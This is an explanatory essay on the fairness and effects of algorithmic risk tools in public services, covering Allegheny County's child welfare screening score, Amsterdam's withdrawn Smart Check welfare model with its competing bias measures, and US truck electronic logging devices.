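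The developers still had a reasonable case for using removal as a proxy. According to Grimon and Mills, it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's files. Grimon and Mills also tested the Colorado score against hospital records, which the developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds doctors associate with maltreatment, and this held within each racial and income group examined. The proxy therefore carries information about harm, but a score can rise with harm within every group and still be too high for one group overall.

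### Whose troubles are on file

The model's input data can also introduce bias. The Data Warehouse holds public records, so it includes mental health treatment that a parent gets through a public programme, but probably not treatment from a private therapist. Among people whose records otherwise matched on everything the model considers, the ACLU audit found scores up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health history on file. Three points can move a child from a score of 15, where the screener decides, to 18, where the county investigates by default.

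Several of the facts are permanent. The developers called them "ever in" variables, because they record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, for example, whatever the charge and whether or not a conviction followed. The audit counted how many households carried such marks in reports from 2010 to 2014:

| Mark on the record | Households with a Black member | Other households |
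|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

Later versions of the tool dropped some of the benefits data, but parents still cannot stop an old jail stay from counting toward the score.

A history of jail or addiction may well predict danger to a child, which is a reason to include these variables. To test how much the model needed them, Gerchick and colleagues refitted it without the juvenile probation data. They compared the two versions by the measure the developers had used, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who later went into foster care above one who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5. Without the probation data, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, and the share of families with a probation record that the model labelled high risk fell by more than 10 per cent.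 Leaving the data out would have barely reduced the model's predictive power by this measure, so the decision to keep them was a matter of policy. The county did not respond to the ACLU's two requests for comment before publication.

### What each party fears

The county worries about the maltreated children it misses. Grimon and Mills calculate that most California children whom investigators first confirmed as maltreated between 2014 and 2019 had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners could look up much the same records as they can now, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. The screeners also never learned what became of the families. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), each call comes with hundreds of data elements, too many for anyone to weigh systematically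 in the time available.

Human judgement also varied between screeners. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners were far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation, even for cases with the same score and similar features. The county asked two ethicists to review the plan for the tool. They argued that not using the most accurate way of predicting risk would itself be ethically troubling, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services endorsed this view in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019). The argument is serious, but its strength depends on what the tool accurately predicts.

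Screeners have a different complaint, according to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022): what the model predicts doesn't match what they have to decide. The model forecasts a court's decision up to two years ahead, while screeners have to decide whether an allegation calls for a visit now, and rely on details of the family's situation that no database holds. Managers had told them little about how the model worked, so they made a game of learning how it behaved. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker searched a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant.

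This discretion seems to have some value. For a time a technical fault produced wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, as described by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that screeners were less likely to follow those than correct ones. But the discretion may not last, because newer screeners, who had never done the job without the tool, followed the score more closely than senior ones did.

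*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven workshops with 35 people, mostly child welfare workers and parents whom an agency had investigated. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child. She expected parents would now have to fight "this computer system" as well as the agency. Others feared that families would hide their difficulties, since asking a public service for help creates records that can later count against them. A private agency's director, herself a former foster child, saw six past cases on a family's file as six failures by the agency to help, rather than as evidence against the family.

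A minority of participants thought that a model with the right data could reduce individual workers' bias "in the meantime", while larger reforms took shape. The workshops document these objections well, but they are weak evidence of how common the objections are in Allegheny, because most participants lived in New York or California and more than a third came through an organisation for parents with experience of the system.

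The children have the most at stake, but the researchers included nobody under 18. Children can be harmed whether the county does too little or too much. A child it overlooks may be injured again or die. If it investigates a safe home, the child may have to undress for strangers who search the cupboards, as one parent at the workshops described it, and may be taken from that home. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, note that agencies face public anger over both kinds of mistake, which adds to the pressure to adopt such tools. For parents, removal is itself a harm, but the model uses it as a sign that harm has occurred.

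### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Some critics fear that a county short of money will one day let the score decide by itself. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect by comparing screeners' decisions on the county's discretionary reports from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical rule that investigates everyone with a score of 15 or more. The rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the screeners.

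The county then pointed out errors in the data and supplied a better set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with these results:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
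| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held up in the second analysis, but the tool alone, which had been more accurate than the screeners in the first, was now slightly less accurate. The researchers concluded that the data could not settle which was more accurate.

The hypothetical rule would also lead to investigations of more children of both races than the screeners' decisions did, which by itself can widen a gap in percentage points. But the ratio widens too, with a Black child 36 per cent more likely than a white child to be investigated under the rule, compared with 16 per cent under the screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the developers never intended the tool to work without people. They are right that it doesn't measure the harm the tool has done, but it does show how much depends on the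 screeners' freedom to disagree with the tool.

The first two rows matter more for judging the tool as the county uses it, and they are nearly identical. Rittenhouse and colleagues find a larger improvement. They followed reports from 2010 to 2020 and calculated the scores that reports made before the tool's launch would have received. Before the launch, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The gap was 6 points among reports with equal scores, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. After the launch, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. As a check, the researchers compared these cases with abuse reports that the county must investigate regardless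 of score, which the tool could not have affected, and the result for removals was similar.

Two of the three authors helped to build the tool, so it is reassuring that outsiders' figures are consistent with theirs on the direction of the change. The size of the change may differ because the re-analysis has data only from January 2015 onward and counts children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues go back to 2010 and count reports. Neither study found that the racial gap grew after the county adopted the tool.

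It is harder to say whether decisions became more accurate. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, written for the county, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted an investigation as correct if the agency took further action, and a dismissal as correct if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to a summary by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy by that standard rose among the children the county investigated and may have fallen among those it did not. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer false positives and false negatives for both races, but they define these errors by later removals from home. All of these measures depend on what callers and officials did next, so they share the weakness of the tool's proxy for harm.

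### A trial that counted injuries

The Colorado study avoids that weakness. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in one of the state's larger counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for roughly half of the households, chosen at random. Staff did not have to look at the score or follow it, but according to their notes they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of cases. The researchers then obtained statewide hospital records.

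They combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergencies, into a single index of harm. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much children typically differ from one another.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
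| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% fewer) | 0.004 |

Children whom the county removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others. The improvement for the average child was about a ninth of that difference.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The fall in injuries is not statistically significant at the conventional cut-off of p = 0.05, and the change in the index only just is. The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not the index or the test on the worst 1 per cent. Visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment were too rare to draw conclusions from. But all six components improved, and when a fault hid the score from staff who should have seen it, the children did no better than the control group.

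With the score, the teams chose better which reports to investigate. Surprisingly, they did so without investigating more of the children with high scores, and they investigated about 30 per cent of reports either way. Children whose reports they dismissed had fewer harmful hospital visits afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6. The meeting notes offer a possible explanation, because staff wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes at home when they could see the score. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of the family's history freed the team to concentrate on the new allegation, which the model does not use.

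The researchers also simulated investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under generous assumptions, this rule did no better than staff using the tool, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated on their own.

The trial provides only weak evidence about race, because just 170 of the children were Black. In the control group, low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. That difference almost vanished with the tool, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Gaps in the harm index between richer and poorer families, and between ethnic groups, also seemed to halve. Grimon and Mills called that result highly significant in an earlier draft, but they have since traced the claim to a software problem and withdrawn it.

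The trial also tested a less directive tool than Allegheny's. The Colorado county set no score above which staff had to investigate, so they could ignore the tool's advice, and a team discussed every case. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps narrowed mostly among high-scoring reports, where investigation is the default. The best evidence on safety therefore comes from a tool with less influence over staff decisions than the one behind the best evidence on racial gaps.

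### Where such tools stand in 2026

In October 2026, Allegheny County still described the tool on its website as part of its screening process, and said that it helps other places decide whether to adopt such a tool. A 2021 ACLU survey found that agencies in at least 26 states had considered predictive tools and that agencies in at least 11 were using them. Grimon and Mills list counties in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California that use versions of the tool they tested.

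Other places have stopped using such tools. Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped private companies' products after short trials because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked, though Los Angeles later turned to the Allegheny developers for a replacement. Oregon abandoned its tool in 2022. One commercial rival, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, shows why these systems shouldn't all be treated alike. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites a study in which the Eckerd tool failed to reduce later maltreatment.

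### Does a biased proxy condemn the tool?

The developers' best reply to their critics is that screening was biased without the tool too. Years before the tool gave them scores, Allegheny's screeners were investigating Black families more often than white families with similar prospects. If the tool makes their decisions somewhat fairer, switching it off because its data are biased would make things worse for the people the critics want to protect.

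The reply is sound but incomplete. A biased score does not have to produce more biased decisions, because people and models make different mistakes and each can correct some of the other's. In Colorado, a model seems to have helped staff prevent injuries even though it predicted removals, a flawed target. So a flawed proxy is not enough reason to reject the tool. But this defence depends on screeners being willing to overrule the tool, and some workers at the workshops expected to take the blame if they did so and a child died.

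It also compares the tool only with past practice. An improvement on 2015 does not justify using juvenile probation data when the county could have had nearly the same predictions without it. The county could also show a score for each child instead of one for the household. Parents have a particular reason to object to the permanent marks, because a jail record will raise the score on every call, whereas a harsh screener may be off duty the next time somebody reports the family. But an auditor can measure the effect of each variable in a model, which nobody can do with a screener's hunch, and Gerchick and colleagues did so for this tool.

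Part of the parents' objection would remain even if the proxy were perfect. In both counties, the tool changed which families the agency investigated but barely changed how many. Choosing families more accurately would do little for someone who thinks that investigating nearly half of these children is far too many. Several workshop participants wanted agencies to use predictions to offer childcare, housing or money instead. Allegheny already has a second model for this purpose, Hello Baby, which supports a three-tier programme of early help for families, according to *AI Mismatches* (2025). Other participants distrusted this approach too, because families who accept help from an agency also come under its scrutiny.

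The factual part of the dispute is easier to settle. None of these Allegheny studies measured whether children suffered fewer injuries once screeners had the score. The county could find out as Grimon and Mills did, by hiding the score for a random set of households and comparing hospital records. If the county believes the tool protects children, it will be reluctant to withhold the score from some of them. It could still randomise the default at 18, or test a version without the permanent marks, and screeners would have a score for every family in either test.

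## Who bears the mistakes: Amsterdam's welfare check

Any score like Allegheny's will flag some people who have done nothing wrong. The city of Amsterdam, unlike most operators, decided in advance how to distribute those mistakes among different groups. It built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and chose a formula to define a fair distribution of wrongful investigations. When the model failed to meet that standard, the city corrected it. The city then tried the model on real applicants and abandoned it in November 2023.

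Outsiders can follow the case in detail because the city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. Such access is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still few independent evaluations of the AI systems that public bodies use in employment and welfare.

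### Fewer investigations, better aimed

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes doubtful ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. His figure appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

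Sources disagree about how much harm a needless investigation does. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, calls investigations "annoying". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls them stressful or even traumatising.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first sorting of welfare applications. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and show less bias than its caseworkers. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Applicants stood to benefit too, because someone who receives too much welfare may have to pay it back. Officials knew how badly such a project could go, since the national government had resigned in 2021 over false fraud accusations against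 parents who claimed childcare benefits.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can stand in for them. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each fact affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One member of the enforcement staff would then check whether the case needed investigating, a second would investigate, and someone from another department would decide on the benefit.

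### A correction that overshot

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of its model on recent applications. Its experts re-examined the applications it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

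The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data, counting some past cases more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases where nothing was wrong. The model thus learned from data in which non-Western applicants had made fewer errors than the files showed. Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

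The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, so both biases had reversed. The model also led to more investigations than the old process, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a real problem.

*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article on the city's research site Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account of the same pilot. It reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight on the number of investigations because Lighthouse had the city's own counts from the pilot. Neither account can establish how accurate the model was. According to Lighthouse Reports,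 the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting by then, so the city had no human decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

The two accounts of bias may even be based on the same numbers. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias if the model had wrongly flagged many more people.

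The model recommended too many investigations because its scores were too high for ordinary applications. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flag only about 7 per cent of people in practice. As a rough illustration, suppose that half of the training cases and 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve investigation. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Among ordinary applications, those odds shrink by a factor of 7/93, so the chance that the application deserves investigation is about 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this problem, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

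### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depends on what one divides by. Lighthouse Reports published enough figures to reconstruct what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deserved investigation | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, but nothing was wrong (false positives) | 177 | 137 |
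| Passed, but deserved investigation (false negatives) | 243 | 261 |
| Passed, and nothing was wrong | 226 | 393 |

About half of these people deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, which suggests that the figures come from the file of past investigations. The figures yield four common measures. The percentages below are as published, and the whole numbers are rounded.

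| Measure | What it divides | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | everyone flagged, by all applicants | 531 / 1,000 = 53.04% | 346 / 1,000 = 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | wrongful flags, by everyone flagged | 177 / 531 = 33.33% | 137 / 346 = 39.60% |
| False positive share | wrongful flags, by all applicants | 177 / 1,000 = 17.68% | 137 / 1,000 = 13.70% |
| False positive rate | wrongful flags, by applicants with nothing wrong | 177 / 403 = 43.88% | 137 / 530 = 25.86% |

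The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes.

Applicants who fill in the form honestly have most reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that the model will flag them anyway. It was 70 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. Investigators see only the people the model flags, so their experience matches the false discovery rate, the share of their investigations that find nothing wrong. Taxpayers who want value from the enforcement budget will also look at this rate, and so might a Dutch applicant under investigation, who could fairly complain that the city had accused Dutch people on weaker grounds.

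The flag rate matters to people who mind the investigations themselves, regardless of the outcome. If half the applicants in a community receive a summons, others may decide not to apply. The flag rate also avoids relying on caseworkers' judgement of who was in the wrong, which the city admitted was open to interpretation.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. The city's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for its own developers, distinguishes assistive systems, which harm people by overlooking them, from punitive systems, which harm people by picking them out. For punitive systems, it recommends comparing false positives. The false positive share is the chance that a member of a given group will be wrongly flagged, so it suits a government that answers to all its residents and wants to spread a burden evenly. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that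 measure too narrowly focused on efficiency.

The choice also had a practical side. The city can calculate the false positive share using only the outcomes for the people it flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, it also has to know how many of the people it didn't flag had done nothing wrong, which it can learn only by investigating people nobody suspects.

The false positive share is a weak measure for groups with few innocent applicants, because it stays small even if the model flags most of them. If 90 per cent of a group's applications deserved investigation, the model could flag every innocent applicant and the share would be only 10 per cent. In the figures above, non-Dutch applicants are at a 29 per cent disadvantage by the false positive share and a 70 per cent disadvantage by the false positive rate. This weakness would have mattered much less in live use, because nearly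 all applicants are innocent. Suppose 4 per cent of one group's applications and 2 per cent of another's deserve investigation, and the false positive share is 5 per cent for both. The false positive rates are then 5.2 and 5.1 per cent.

None of the four measures counts the people the model missed. A missed error costs the public money and can also hurt the applicant, who may spend the benefit and then have to repay it.

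### What no score can equalise

Two papers explain why the measures conflict. Both respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct.

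Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the two with an equation that holds for any system that flags people:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of a group who belong to the category the system is meant to detect. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flags that are correct, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate. The false negative rate is the proportion of people in the category whom the system fails to flag.

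Suppose flags are equally reliable for two groups (they have the same PPV), but the groups' base rates differ. If their false negative rates are equal, only p / (1 − p) differs on the right-hand side, so their false positive rates must differ. The two groups therefore cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. (This assumes that some flags are right and some are wrong. If no flag is wrong, the false positive rate is zero for everyone.) In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 63 per cent higher for black defendants than for white defendants.

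Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They start from three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a given probability as their score, that proportion really belong to the category. Among those with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 per cent do.
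- Balance for the negative class: people outside the category have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people in the category have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the available facts allow perfect prediction. Even nearly meeting them requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to Amsterdam's caseworkers as much as to Smart Check.

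These results are narrower than people often suppose. Reducing bias by one definition need not increase it by another, even if base rates differ, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. The false positive share is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so two groups with the same flag rate and false discovery rate also have the same false positive share, whatever their base rates. If the base rates differ, however, the groups' false positive rates must differ too, because the false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the proportion of the group with nothing wrong.

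Amsterdam's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had left the results for Dutch applicants alone and changed those for non-Dutch applicants to match, with 346 flags per 1,000 people, 137 of them wrong. This is how the differences between the two groups would have changed, in percentage points:

| Difference between groups | First model | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 0 |
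| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 9.4 |

Every difference shrinks, and three disappear, but the method is scarcely better than a lottery at choosing which non-Dutch applicants to investigate. Of the 346 it would pick, 137 would have nothing wrong, compared with about 139 if the city picked at random. It would find 209 of the non-Dutch cases that deserve investigation instead of 354. It would also require the city to treat people differently according to their nationality, which the developers had deliberately kept out of the model's inputs. So the fairness measures need not conflict at every step, but reducing the differences can make the model less accurate.

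The reweighted model got worse by some measures as it improved by others. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. So did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, a group the city had not checked. Both increases resulted from the particular correction the team made and were not required by either theorem.

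Both theorems also take the recorded outcomes as given. In the first model's data, city employees had judged that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. If employees had wrongly given that label to 127 of the 597 non-Dutch people who received it, the true base rates would be equal, and the theorems would not prevent a score from meeting every condition. A model trained on the biased labels would still fail to meet them all, and the city's tests could not have exposed the bias, just as removal records could not in Allegheny.

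### Stop, continue or never start

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city. In March 2022, before anyone had found bias in the model, it asked the city to stop the project. It objected to the use of age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control, but its main argument was that running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables, and carried on.

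At a fraud rate of 3 per cent, the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, and that caseworkers already read every application. But the council's objection does not depend much on the exact figure, and a better model would not answer it, because even a flawless one would have to profile more than 1,500 people who had committed no fraud to find the 48. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted the tool because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But people who may have to open their door to an investigator know something about the harm a false positive does, which the city had no measure of.

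Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city, considered the project wrong in principle. According to Pulitzer Center, he told the reporters that the city had used every responsible-AI tool on "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that it is illegitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour, because nobody can predict what they will do. This objection fits Smart Check poorly, since the model estimated whether a form someone had already submitted was correct. His stronger argument is that correcting bias against one group can leave bias against smaller groups within it. Reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, and correcting for that might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. The smaller the group, the harder it is to detect bias against it. In his formal advice to the city in November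 2023, he also argued that nobody had shown the tool was useful enough to justify the risk.

The project team wanted more time, and de Koning suggested another 12 months. Some of the faults looked fixable, especially the threshold. The team could also have kept testing without putting applicants at risk, as it had in 2022, when its experts re-examined flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. But the city had already spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, and one councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the money might have done more good if spent on staff to contact people personally.

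Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this unsatisfying and described the choice as "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory, and added that the council had always said so.

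Berkers and Chen are right to criticize the alderman's reason for withdrawing the model, because no process can offer certainty that it does not discriminate, and the caseworkers couldn't offer it either. But there was a good reason to withdraw it. By the journalists' figures, the model flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at choosing them, so applicants would have faced a new risk for no clear gain. The city still has a duty to address the bias it found in its own staff.

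### Amsterdam since the pilot

The city council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024, and the Participation Council ceased to exist that year. Bodaar has said the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The tool's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use. The entry still describes the tool as fairer and more accurate than staff, which is what the city believed before the pilot.

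Progress on the caseworkers' bias has been slower. The city promised a report on it, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. A draft city document describes a new budget indicator, the percentage of residents who feel that the city's work and income services treat them properly. This is useful to know, but someone can be treated politely and still have been selected because of bias.

National rules have moved towards a standard that public bodies could meet. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that they may use risk profiling without a specific law if they satisfy five conditions. For example, they must assess and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. The government accepted this advice. In the Dutch law article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, Çapkurt (2025) doubts that the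 advice fully respects European law.

De Zwart had asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Amsterdam now does something a little closer to that. Since July 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, it has used a model to identify requests for local tax relief that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision. In the handbook's terms this is an assistive system, so the mistake to watch for is a false negative, where the model misses a valid request from a resident on a low income. But the model considers only people who have already asked for relief, so it doesn't help those who don't know they can ask.

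## Monitoring workers to protect the public: logging devices and cameras for drivers

Drivers can change how they drive in response to monitoring, unlike the people in Amsterdam, who had already sent in their forms when the model scored them. If a government or an employer monitors one kind of risk, a driver under pressure can take more of another kind, and the roads may end up no safer. Something like this seems to have happened after the United States required electronic monitors in nearly all long-distance trucks.

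Federal rules allow truck drivers 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working window, after at least 10 hours off duty. Other road users have a large stake in these limits. In 2010, 76 per cent of the people who died in crashes involving large trucks were in other vehicles, according to *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logs, which some falsified. Anthony Foxx, then transport secretary, called the logs "virtually impossible to verify" in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Logging Devices to be Required Across Commercial Truck and Bus Industries* (2015). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had first petitioned for automatic recorders more than 29 years earlier,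 according to its *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books*.

FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) required most drivers to replace paper logs with electronic logging devices by 18 December 2017. The device connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck moves. The rule exempts trucks older than model year 2000 and drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30. The device only keeps a record, and roadside inspectors or the driver's employer decide how to act on it.

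The agency forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued those gains at $572 million a year in 2013 dollars, against costs of $1,836 million. The rule passed its cost-benefit test only because the agency also expected $2,438 million a year in paperwork savings.

### How a limit on hours becomes pressure to speed

Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile and has a 594-mile route. With 11 hours of driving, an average of 54 mph is enough. Then a loading dock keeps the truck waiting for five hours. The wait counts towards the 14-hour window, so nine hours remain, and the same route needs 66 mph. (It needs nearly 70 if the driver also takes the half-hour break that the rules require after eight hours of driving.)

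With a paper log, the driver could understate the wait, drive for 11 hours at 54 mph and finish 16 hours after starting work. That is illegal, and dangerous if the driver is tired. The logging device prevents this by measuring hours, but it also puts pressure on the driver to go faster. The driver can either keep to 54 mph, stopping 108 miles short and losing $64.80, or drive faster. A truck at 66 mph has 49 per cent more kinetic energy than at 54 mph.

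The example depends on nobody paying for the wait, which is realistic. Levinson (2023) notes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that trucking firms mostly pay long-distance drivers by the mile, time at the dock is often unpaid, and shippers have no incentive to load quickly.

Hours are also only a proxy for tiredness, since a driver can be well within the limits at four in the morning after a bad night's sleep. Still, fatigue and speeding are both real risks. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, a 2026 review of 53 major truck crashes in North America, found several in which drivers failed to react to slow traffic, often after long hours at the wheel, and several that involved speeding. The sample is too small and selective to show which risk is worse.

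### What happened after December 2017

Weeks before the rule took effect, DiGiacomo (2017) told a congressional committee, on behalf of an association of more than 8,000 small carriers, that the devices would not significantly improve safety.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether they did, using four million roadside inspections and every crash serious enough for federal records between January 2017 and 1 September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed logging devices years before, so the rule changed little for them. The study used eight of these carriers as a control group and compared the changes at small carriers with the changes at these eight. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a hard winter.

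Drivers obeyed the limits much more often. According to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works, carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the rule. But they also had 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Crashes among small carriers did not fall, and may have risen. The researchers call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for when people who can no longer commit one offence commit another instead.

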